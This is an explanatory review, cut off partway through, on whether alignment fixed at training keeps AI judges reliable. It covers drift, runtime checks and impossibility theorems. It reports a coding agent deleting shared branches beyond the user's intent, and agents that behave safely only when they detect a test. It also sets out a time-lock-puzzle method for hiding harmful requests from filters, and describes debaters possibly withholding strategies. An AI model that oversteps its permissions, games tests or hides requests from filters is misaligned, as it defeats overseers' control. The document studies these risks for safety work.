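# Can alignment fixed at training keep an AI system's judgements reliable over time?

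## What evaluative behaviour is and what could make it change

An AI system shows evaluative behaviour when it scores, ranks, approves, rejects or criticises something, including its own proposed actions. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, now do much of this work. A model that does this work is called a judge, and it may judge a school essay, another model's answer or a command about to run on somebody's computer. Developers set much of a judge's standard during training. Other people then rely on the judge for months or years while the models, users and requirements around it change. Researchers disagree about whether training alone can keep its verdicts good over that time, and about how much checks on the running system can add.

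In AI peer review, for example, the verdict is a rating with a written critique. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, except for three that a safety filter kept from one reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference.

The second example is a yes-or-no judgement about the actions of a coding agent, a language model that writes software by running commands on a user's machine. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, needed the user's approval to run commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which another model approves or blocks these actions instead. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared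 server and issued a command to delete them. The right verdict is to block the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

For the third, suppose a woman tells a chat assistant that she will leave her job to open a bakery, and asks whether the plan is sound. The assistant replies with a few paragraphs of praise and doubt. Nobody records a score, and nobody else is likely to read the reply. A good verdict would not depend on whether she seemed to be hoping for a yes, but it could take years to find out whether the verdict she got was good.

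### How a standard gets into a model

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. The developers then adjust the main model until its answers get high scores. The amount of data can be modest. According to *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), one well-known collection holds 161,000 comparisons.

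The reward model is a measurable proxy for the quality that the developers care about. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a critique of these methods, points out that a single choice reveals little. The person who clicked on answer A may have acted out of deep conviction, on a whim or because they misread answer B, and the record looks the same in every case.

In Constitutional AI, developers write down principles, the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and training on the revisions teaches it to answer that way from the start. The principles can conflict, as "be helpful" and "be harmless" do whenever a useful answer is also dangerous. Training then sets the balance between them in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). Spizzirri objects that even the designers cannot easily read that balance from the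 weights.

A static alignment constraint is a standard of conduct or judgement that training sets and nobody revises while the system is in use. An AI judge seldom relies on such a constraint alone. The model that approves commands in Claude Code, for example, also works from a written template, which contains more than twenty default rules about what to block and a slot where users list the servers and services they trust. Anyone with access can edit this template without changing the model's weights. So when a judge goes wrong, it matters whether the fault lies in its training or in outdated instructions.

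### Checks on a running system

A runtime check is anything that inspects or limits a system's outputs or actions while it runs. A check is rule-based if its verdict follows from an explicit rule, and model-based if a trained model gives the verdict. Claude Code's auto mode uses both. A fixed list lets through tools that cannot alter anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and a further rule lets through edits inside the user's project. A model judges shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

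Ng and colleagues sort runtime checks mainly by when they act. Preventive checks screen an action before it happens, detective checks monitor for trouble during or after it, and corrective checks respond to trouble, for instance by undoing a change or calling a person. Ng and colleagues also include structural limits, such as a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that confines the agent whatever it tries. OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval.

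A model-based check is itself a judge with its own training and blind spots, so anything that can make a judge less reliable over time can do the same to the check. Rules have no weights to change, but they also become outdated. When auto mode starts, Anthropic suspends the user-written permissions it knows to be dangerously broad, but it concedes that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

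### Five things that can change

It helps to write down what "going wrong" means. Let $V_{\theta}(x,c)$ be the verdict that a judge with weights $\theta$ gives on item $x$ when it has context $c$ in front of it. Let $S_t(x)$ be the verdict that the intended standard calls for at time $t$, and $D_t$ the mix of items that arrive at that time. The error rate is then

$$E_t = \Pr_{x \sim D_t}\left[\,V_{\theta_t}(x,c_t) \neq S_t(x)\,\right].$$

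Drift is any change over time in the verdicts or in their agreement with the standard. It can start in anything whose symbol has a $t$.

The weights change when developers train a model further or replace it with a newer one. If a replacement changes the verdicts on the same items, the change is called a version shift. Users do not always choose when a model is replaced. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade student essays through a commercial service, and the provider withdrew one partway through the study.

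Context is everything the model reads before it gives a verdict: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the product has saved from earlier sessions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) includes a small test of how much context affects verdicts when the weights don't change. Models that had already reviewed about two dozen papers received them again in a new session and were asked for a percentile and a chance of acceptance, but no review. The new percentiles correlated with the old ones at 0.90 for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 0.54 for GPT-6 Astra. Other changes of context had almost no effect. When references and appendices were added, both models kept their original rating on every paper that fitted the input limit.

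The mix of items a judge scores can also shift away from the kind it was tested on. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that one version of the open model Mistral-Small gave 93 percent of 300 research proposals the same score. The same version could still tell better from worse on 48 code-review items, so testing it only on code would not have revealed the problem.

People also learn what a judge rewards. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper's source text and an AI-written review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites added no new science, but they raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Some of that gain may be fair, since clear writing is part of what reviewers grade. But unlike an ordinary change of subject matter, this kind of rewriting steers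 papers towards whatever the judge overrates, so $D_t$ in the formula begins to depend on $V$. A judge that never changes probably makes this easier, because people have more time to learn what it rewards.

Last, the standard itself can change. A method that counted as new in 2024 may be routine two years later, and a reviewer that still praises its novelty is mistaken. The standard can also change overnight. If a company turns a test server into a live one on Tuesday, the same command to wipe it that was acceptable on Monday becomes disastrous.

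This is how a frozen judge, one whose weights stay the same, can give the same verdicts for years and still become wrong. Suppose it accepts or rejects 100 papers, and people agree with it on 85. Two years later it gives the same 100 verdicts, but people have changed their minds about 20 of the 85, so agreement has dropped to 65. A set of human-labelled items like this one, which the judge scores repeatedly, is called an anchor set and is the usual tool for detecting drift. It can reveal changes in the judge's verdicts, but detecting a change in people's standards also requires new human labels.

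A judge can therefore be highly consistent without being accurate. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents open research problems, GPT-6 Astra as judge gave 86.5 percent of submissions the same overall grade in all four of its runs, against 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of GPT-6 Astra's consistency on the later decisions arose because it had let no submission past the earlier ones, and a judge that fails every submission gives the same verdict each time. For this reason, *Into the Unknown* compared the judge's verdicts with expert criticism. Averaging many runs does not solve the problem either. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made a model's essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

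### Four positions

The insufficiency claim is that static alignment constraints alone cannot maintain the quality of an AI system's evaluations. Spizzirri states it most fully and attributes the problem to closure, the point at which a specification can no longer be revised by the process it governs. Spizzirri writes about values in general, and judging is one application. In 2022, *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* had already proposed that if advanced systems turn out to have aims that change during their lifetime, the task is to guide the change, because no set of aims chosen beforehand will stay in force.

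The runtime-sufficiency claim is that checks on the running system can sustain evaluation quality whatever the state of the model's training. Ng and colleagues come closest to making this claim. They want the surrounding software to enforce safety as a contract, with no need to trust the model. But they stop short of the full claim. They discuss safety, which is narrower than good judgement, call for several independent layers, and conclude that the unit of safety is "not only the model".

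A third view is that well-designed training lasts. This view requires that a model which learns to satisfy enough varied requirements will also satisfy those it was not trained on, but not that developers foresee every case. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) formalises this view mathematically by treating the training proxies as a sample from a wider population of requirements and asking when success on the sample carries over to the rest. Its theorem on how to optimise for the observed requirements does not establish that the result generalises to the others. The paper therefore offers a framework in which the view could be right, but does not claim that present models support it.

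Others hold that both layers are needed, and companies that sell agents build their products this way. Anthropic trains its models to behave well and then uses a classifier to check their actions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Spizzirri partly agrees, since *The Specification Trap* calls for correct specification, monitoring and containment for bounded tools, and applies its harsher diagnosis only to autonomous systems.

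Two confusions make these positions look further apart than they are. One is mistaking "no guarantee" for "will fail". *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every test of its inputs and outputs and still turn to forbidden behaviour after a single further training step, even on harmless data. How many real models are like that has to be measured, so someone who believes that good training usually lasts can accept the proof in full. Spizzirri also states that the programme does not claim "that we have proved the current paradigm cannot work".

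The other confusion is between preventing harmful actions and keeping judgements good. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a customer list is safe to publish. A sandbox with no network access stops the upload, but the agent still holds the wrong opinion, which may reappear in its next memo. With a paper reviewer, there is often no action to stop, because an undeserved 6 out of 10 is a well-formed output and a permission list cannot be used to distinguish it from a deserved one. Rules do help where a judgement rests on a fact that software can look up. Ng and colleagues would have the system refuse a legal brief until it has confirmed that the cited cases exist. Whether the brief's argument is good remains a matter of judgement. Evidence that a check reduces damage therefore supports the runtime-sufficiency claim only in part.

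### Measuring a judge

A made-up example shows the main measures and how they can give different results. A person and two judges rate five commands for danger from 0 to 10, and a rating of 6 or above blocks the command.

| Command | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Edit a settings file | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Install a package | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Delete a shared branch | 6 | 8 | 8 |
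| Upload a password file | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Agreement with humans is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a person's. On the decision to block or allow, each judge agrees with the person on four of the five commands, or 80 percent. On the exact scores, judge A never agrees with the person, and judge B agrees on three commands.

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the items in the same order, regardless of the scores they give. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that both raters order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. Judge A gets a perfect 1. Judge B reverses one pair out of ten, the last two commands, and gets 0.8. A's fault is easier to repair, because subtracting two from all its scores makes them match the person's exactly. No uniform shift of B's scores would put the password file back above the branch. Zhang and Yang make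 the same distinction between a shifted scale and a changed order when they compare versions of a judge.

A constant shift in scores changes neither rank correlation nor ordinary correlation, so both can hide large differences in strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve essay graders had similar ordinary correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. The choice of grader could decide whether a student reaches a fixed pass mark.

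A yes-or-no check can fail in two ways: a false alarm blocks something harmless, and a miss lets something dangerous through. Judge A raises a false alarm on one of the three harmless commands and misses nothing. Judge B raises no false alarms but misses one of the two dangerous commands, the one involving the password file. Their 80 percent agreement hid this difference. Agreement is nearly useless when danger is rare. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a check that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, a separate agent that approves commands for Codex, approves around 99 percent of the commands it receives. Without labels for those commands, we can't tell from this figure whether the check is excellent or does almost nothing.

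Lowering one error rate usually raises the other. The classifier in Claude Code works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower look at whatever the filter flagged. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. For the two stages together, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions and a miss rate of 17 percent on 52 dangerous actions. About nine of the 52 got through, and a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 percent.

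All these measures use human verdicts as the reference, but people also disagree with one another. Baumann and colleagues found that AI review scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, but at 0.49 with other AI scores. Noise in the human scores must account for some of the gap. They also compared both kinds of score with the final decisions on 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one in about 82 percent of pairings, and a higher average AI score in 71 percent. The human scores therefore matched the decisions more closely, though the decision-makers had presumably read the human reviews first.

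## What theory proves about fixed constraints and about filters

When two reviewers score the same paper differently, anyone who trains a judge on their scores has to average them, take a vote or pick a side. Spizzirri argues that no such choice will stay right as the system and its surroundings change. Other researchers have proved theorems that point to a similar conclusion. Some limit what tests can establish about a trained model, and others limit how well filters can catch its mistakes.

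### The closure argument

Spizzirri asks whether training can give a system robust alignment, meaning that the system keeps the same basic commitments when it gains new abilities, meets situations its training did not cover or gets access to new tools. He thinks three old philosophical problems stand in the way.

David Hume pointed out that facts alone never entail what ought to be. Training data consist of facts, for example that 70 percent of raters preferred the more polite of two reviews. More ratings make that percentage more precise, but they can't show whether politeness should count. Developers could assume that people's choices reveal a utility function, a single numerical ranking of all outcomes, and estimate that function from the data. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a view about what matters, and that it is mistaken.

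He takes the reason from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common scale. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no utility function captures human values completely. Engineers can track several objectives separately and discard only the options that are worse than another on every objective, but this usually leaves more than one option. A content moderator, for example, must still leave a post up or take it down, and either choice means weighing free expression against safety.

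The third problem is the frame problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a reasoning program could work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri extends the problem to values, because a system in wide use changes the world for which its developers chose its values. Suppose they train an assistant to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The assistant later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean that its explanations are clear or that they are faithful, two properties that used to go together and that the training never distinguished. He argues that new ratings would not help, since the raters can't tell a faithful explanation from an invented one either.

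Each problem has a partial remedy, but according to Spizzirri each remedy depends on solving the other problems. Learning values from large amounts of behaviour works only if the data converge on one target, and Berlin's pluralism implies that they won't. Weighting several objectives requires grounds for the weights, and facts about behaviour can't supply them. The developers then fix their choice in a model while the concepts keep changing.

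This shows at most that no complete solution exists. Exam boards mark essays every year without having solved any of the three problems, relying on rough agreement, appeals and revised mark schemes. Spizzirri could accept this example, since a fixed specification has no appeals or revisions.

Spizzirri has softened his claim over time. The February 2026 version of the paper had the subtitle "Why Content-Based AI Value Alignment Cannot Produce Robust Alignment", and in it he wrote that the argument proves this. In the April version, which has a softer title, he attributes the problem to closure instead of specification as such, and calls his central prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". He also writes that a closed system that stayed robustly aligned as its abilities, independence and circumstances changed would refute the theory.

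The April version divides closure into four dimensions to make it checkable. The examples in the last column apply these dimensions to an AI system that reviews papers.

| Dimension | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter closure | The weights, once the system is in use | The same weights score this year's papers and next year's |
| Objective closure | The loss or reward that training optimises | Developers keep rewarding agreement with scores from 2024 |
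| Oversight closure | The system's behaviour, because human correction has stopped or become a formality | A committee member approves every review unread |
| Conceptual closure | The categories through which the system interprets values | "Novel" keeps the meaning it had in 2024 |

Spizzirri counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its weights or oversight change. There are therefore three levels of updating. Scheduled retraining replaces the weights, perhaps with new preference data, and then leaves the target fixed until the next round. Test-time training keeps adjusting a model's weights while people use it, but keeps the same objective and concepts. Under what he calls open specification, the target and concepts themselves change continuously, through dealings with people and the consequences of the system's own actions. He thinks only open specification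 escapes the trap, though he concedes that the objection that it is "a placeholder for a solution" has force.

### Does retraining answer it?

Spizzirri writes that retraining every hour instead of every month makes a specification less stale but does not change its logical status. Someone who relies on a judge, though, cares mostly about staleness. Suppose the right verdict changes on 1 percent of items each month, and developers retrain the judge on current labels every six months. If each retraining catches up completely, outdated standards add at most 6 percentage points to the error rate, and about 3 on average. Retraining twice as often halves both figures. The judge may therefore be good enough throughout, even though its specification is still closed.

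Retraining may not catch up completely. In the transparency example, the new labels repeat the old mistake because the raters can't see it. But an open specification that learned from the same people would repeat it too, so the example shows a limit of human feedback and gives no reason to prefer continuous revision to scheduled revision. If somebody found a way to check explanations against what the model had computed, ordinary retraining could use the results.

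The argument also depends on what counts as part of the system. A model with frozen weights can't revise its own standard, but the system looks much more open if it includes the company that reads complaints about the model, rewrites its instructions and trains its successor. Spizzirri excludes this kind of revision by asking whether the system's concepts can change "without external retraining". He gives little reason to think that revision inside the model would be more reliable than revision by the people around it, and it could well be less reliable. He grants that values formed inside the model might diverge from human ones, that people might manipulate the process, and that the monitoring it needs could become closed too. An AI reviewer that kept learning its standards from the people it dealt with would learn partly from authors who want higher scores.

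For evidence, Spizzirri cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues on "agentic misalignment". By his account, leading models that worked as agents with tools misbehaved much more often than standard evaluations had suggested. This is a gap between two settings, which can appear without any time passing. In the error formula, the items $D$ and the context $c$ changed, while the weights $\theta$ and the standard $S$ need not have. The result counts against the view that good training carries over to new situations, but it doesn't show that a judge gets worse after nine months of doing the same job.

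Spizzirri says a planned second paper will develop the closure mechanism formally, with a theorem about systems that developers train, freeze and then monitor through a proxy. That paper might strengthen the argument, but it does not seem to be public yet. For now, the closure argument gives a reason to expect trouble from fixed standards, most of all in autonomous agents, without an estimate of how much or how soon.

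### Models that match until the next update

Developers change many models after testing them, and the theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* is about such changes. It starts from a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give for it. For a model that judges commands, one pair might be "wipe the live server" and "approve". An update is one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on some data. A model counts as aligned if it produces none of the forbidden pairs, and as robust to a particular update if it still produces none after that update.

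A model with two weights is enough to show how being aligned and being robust can come apart. Let

$$f(x) = w_2\,w_1\,x .$$

A balanced model has weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$, and a lopsided one has $(10, 0.1)$. Only the product of the weights affects the output, and it is 1 in both cases, so the models give the same output for every input. Both then get one training step of size 0.1 on the loss $(f(1) - 1.1)^2/2$, which sets a target output of 1.1 instead of the current 1. The gradient for each weight is $f(1) - 1.1$ times the other weight.

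| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| $f(1)$ before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.01, −1) |
| Weights after | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| $f(1)$ after | 1.02 | 2.00 |

To fit the data, each model's output needed to rise by 0.1. The balanced model's output rose by 0.02. The lopsided model's rose by 1.00, because its large first weight gave its small second weight a large gradient. If 2.00 were a forbidden answer, the lopsided model would have passed every test before the update and failed immediately after it.

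The proof in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* does the same thing with a large network. It inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers. The two cancel out, so the outputs are unchanged, but the gradients change. Under mild technical conditions, for any given data, however harmless, one can choose the matrix so that a single update on that data makes the model produce a forbidden output of one's choice. The paper also states that a larger network can hide more forbidden pairs, and that with a hidden layer $h$ units wide, one update can bring out as many as $h - 1$ of them.

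Under the theorem's demanding definition, a model is robust only if it stays aligned after a step of any size. The balanced model fails this test too, since a step of about 4.1 would also take it to 2.00, but the two models do differ at any ordinary step size. The experiments in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* confirm that language models can pass standard safety tests and then misbehave after one harmless update, although the researchers deliberately trained these models to do so.

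The theorem applies when developers train an existing judge further and assume that the earlier test results still hold. It does not apply to a frozen judge, which never gets an update. Someone who could read the weights of the lopsided model would notice the imbalance at once. Anyone can also test a model again after the update, and doing so would have exposed the answer of 2.00.

### What tests can certify

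Testing a system again after every update leaves open what each round of testing can establish. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers procedures that inspect a system and declare it aligned or unaligned. An ideal procedure would be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never fails an aligned one) and tractable (its running time stays manageable as systems get larger). Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three if alignment means correct behaviour on every input in an open-ended domain. Unlike Spizzirri, Agarwal assumes that we already have a correct definition of alignment, so this difficulty would remain even if the philosophical ones were solved.

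One of two separate barriers is computational. For a common kind of neural network, checking a property over all inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known method handles every case in reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can determine, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property. Deployed language models have limited memory and numerical precision, so Agarwal applies only the NP-hardness result to them.

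The other barrier is a shortage of evidence, which Agarwal illustrates with a very small system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. An inspector who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets nine 1s from each. If she passes both, she certifies a misaligned system. To be sure of never doing that using only these tests, she has to reject every system that gives nine 1s, which includes every aligned one.

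She could not tell the two systems apart because she chose her tests badly; the single input 0.05 would have separated them. Agarwal proves that if the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the worst place for her tests, a sound inspector who runs $n$ tests must wrongly reject the aligned systems in an interval of width at least $1/(2(n+1))$. An inspector who knows where the boundary lies needs about one test, and one who can read the threshold needs none. The proof of the evidence barrier assumes that the inspector sees only the outputs for the inputs she tries, so it limits testing from outside more than inspection in general.

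Any two of the three properties are compatible. For example, a procedure can be sound and tractable if it covers only a limited range of inputs. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above a safety limit, then ran a sound verifier on it. The verifier certified up to 49 percent of the intended region, but its result for the region as a whole was inconclusive. The network was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have been safe everywhere in the region, in which case a sound verifier could not have certified all of it.

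Most tests of AI judges give up soundness because they estimate an error rate from a sample, and the estimate applies to items like those in the sample. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which inputs it covers and which it does not. For a judge in long use, the claim should also have a date, since the mix of items can drift out of the tested range while the claim stays the same.

Sampling has a further weakness if the system can tell it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes two agents that cross a grid with deadly lava on it. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, so their test records are identical.

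Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises the example. It assumes that testers observe only finitely many interactions, that an agent's behaviour may depend on cues linked to the test, and that some aligned and misaligned agents act alike in every tested interaction but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour alone can tell those agents apart. The last assumption nearly states the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result.

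A second result in the paper is more useful, because it gives a limit on how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests. Let $R$ record whether an interaction is a test or real use, with both equally likely, and let $Z$ be what the agent observes. If $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the amount of information that the observations carry about the setting, measured in nats. If this information is 0.005 nats, $V$ is at most 0.1. A judge that approved 1 percent of dangerous commands in such tests could then approve at most 11 percent in use. If the agent can always recognise a test, the information is about 0.69 nats and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Test items that look just like live work therefore yield stronger evidence. They are hard to produce,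 because any difference between the test mix and the live mix counts as information.

### The matching limit on filters

If tests can't guarantee that a model will behave, a developer might filter its inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters have similar limits. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter, which reads each request and decides whether to pass it to the model. The filter must let through many different innocent requests. Its makers may query the model while building it, but in use the filter lacks full access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model.

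Under these conditions, there are models for which every such filter fails. An attacker can produce harmful requests that no fast filter can tell from innocent ones, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can solve a time-lock puzzle given enough time, but only its maker can solve it quickly.

The version that Ball and colleagues use works by repeated squaring. Start with a number $r$, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by $n$, and repeat this $t$ times to get

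$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n .$$

With $r = 2$, $n = 77$ and $t = 10$, the successive squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can take a shortcut. By a rule of number theory, she can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with 4, its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, and $2^4$ is 16. When the two primes are enormous, the assumption is that nobody else can find a shortcut and that even many computers working together cannot speed up the squaring.

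The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. To hide the encrypted text, she has a language model write a prompt and uses the encrypted text, which looks random, to determine the choices the model would normally make at random. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model that Ball and colleagues construct recovers the choices from the prompt, does the squaring, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to do the squaring, so it detects nothing unusual. Two further theorems show that even filters that run for much longer fail if the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses a public key that the model has issued.

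A separate theorem covers filters on outputs. For any model, there is another model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm is designed for the proof and counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution.

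No ordinary model behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may be contrived, but they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for instance, attackers stole over 60 million dollars by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason to distrust a prompt filter as the only defence against determined attackers, but it does not justify the paper's broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, since the theorems show only that some models defeat them.

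Ball and colleagues also note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. That leaves many uses for rule-based checks. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction to delete a shared branch inside an innocent-looking prompt, but the agent still has to issue the delete command, and a permission list can block it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for rule-based gatekeepers too. According to its title, such a gatekeeper fails by leaving some safe programs uncertified, which makes it less convenient but no less safe.

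The results are more troubling for model-based checks, especially where the harm lies in a bad judgement. A filter much weaker than the model may not be able to interpret everything the model can. But if the filter is just as capable, Ball and colleagues ask who will align the filter. They ask the same question about a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have trustworthy AI systems without goals of their own guard more powerful agents. If the guard is as capable as the agent and can be trusted, why not have it do the work instead? One possible answer is that checking can be easier than doing, as with a proof or a program that comes with tests. But checking a verdict on whether a paper is important probably isn't much easier than reaching one.

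Combining training with filters does not automatically restore a guarantee. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses the usual combination, in which training makes bad outputs rarer but not impossible, and filters with limited computing power screen for those that remain.

### Bounding drift by continued training

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose using the check to keep training the model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. During training, two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is right. In their version, one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A simulated human judge settles the small claims at the end, and the debaters are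 rewarded accordingly. The aim is to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.

The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as possible. Second, when they play that well, at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of their answers are wrong. Third, the error rate in use never rises above a slightly larger $\varepsilon$. Fourth, the setting can tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

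The third step is the claim that continued training corrects drift. While the agent is in use, every answer and action goes through debate, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals with the same reward as before. If new kinds of question make the agent perform worse, the debates reveal the errors and training corrects them. The agent remains under the same pressure to be right as during its original training, even if it only pretended to be honest then.

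A mathematical result on this kind of training indicates how much loss drift could cause. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible loss from one decision, $k$ the number of decisions between retrainings and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, training can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision is of the order of $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks over time. If $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and the constant in front is 1, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million. Retraining twice as often would halve both averages.

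Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, because a good average doesn't rule out a single catastrophic mistake. Their agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each run of perhaps 12 hours. Before anyone uses the agent's final paper, a specially trained checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. The drift argument fails in a high-stakes setting, because one error could cause catastrophic damage before the next retraining.

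Debaters might also avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The human judgements that the simulated judge imitates must be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind today.

Even if the argument worked, it would not answer Spizzirri. Continued training changes the model's weights but not the reward function, so it can hold the agent to an outdated standard without revealing that the standard is outdated. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, which are the ones Spizzirri cares about most. The proposal does answer the simpler claim that training is insufficient because new inputs must eventually undo whatever it achieved. If the debates keep identifying errors correctly and the stakes stay low, that kind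 of drift has a limit.

### Worst cases and ordinary systems

Most of the negative theorems prove either that a bad model, prompt or boundary exists, or that no method handles every case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however slightly a proxy is allowed to differ from what people value, some proxy within that limit leads to catastrophe. But it describes the proxy in its own proof as "not particularly natural", and expects natural proxies to do well if they match human values closely enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws on Agarwal to argue that general guarantees are out of reach, but accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

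A theory needs assumptions about which cases are common to show that models of a given kind usually fail, rather than just that some model fails. Learning theory uses such assumptions to work out how many examples a learner must see before it does well on new ones from the same source. *Alignment via Generalization* treats whole requirements as the examples, each with its own measure of error, source of data and limit on acceptable error. It studies how many requirements a learner must learn from before it does well on the whole family of them. For a judge, the equivalent question would be how many kinds of document it must learn to assess before people can trust it with a new kind. Any answer depends on how well the family of requirements represents what people want, and a family chosen this year may represent next year's standards badly.

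The theorems matter most when someone or something is searching for the worst case. An attacker does this by probing a filter, and an author does a milder version by rewriting a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a good review. Training can also do it unintentionally, when it pushes a model hard towards behaviour that a flawed reward scores too highly. Students who don't know how an AI judge works aren't searching for its worst case when it scores their essays, and the theorems give no estimate of how fast its verdicts will go wrong.

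## Experiments that compare successive versions of a judge

Organisations that rely on an AI judge usually move to a newer version when one comes out. The instructions, the pass mark and the items stay the same, so if the verdicts change systematically, the new model must be the cause. Researchers can study such changes quickly by giving both versions the same items in the same week. Four studies from 2026 compared versions on research proposals, conference papers, school essays and chatbot answers.

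### How often one version disagrees with itself

The same judge can give different verdicts when run twice on the same input, so researchers need to measure this variation before comparing versions. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

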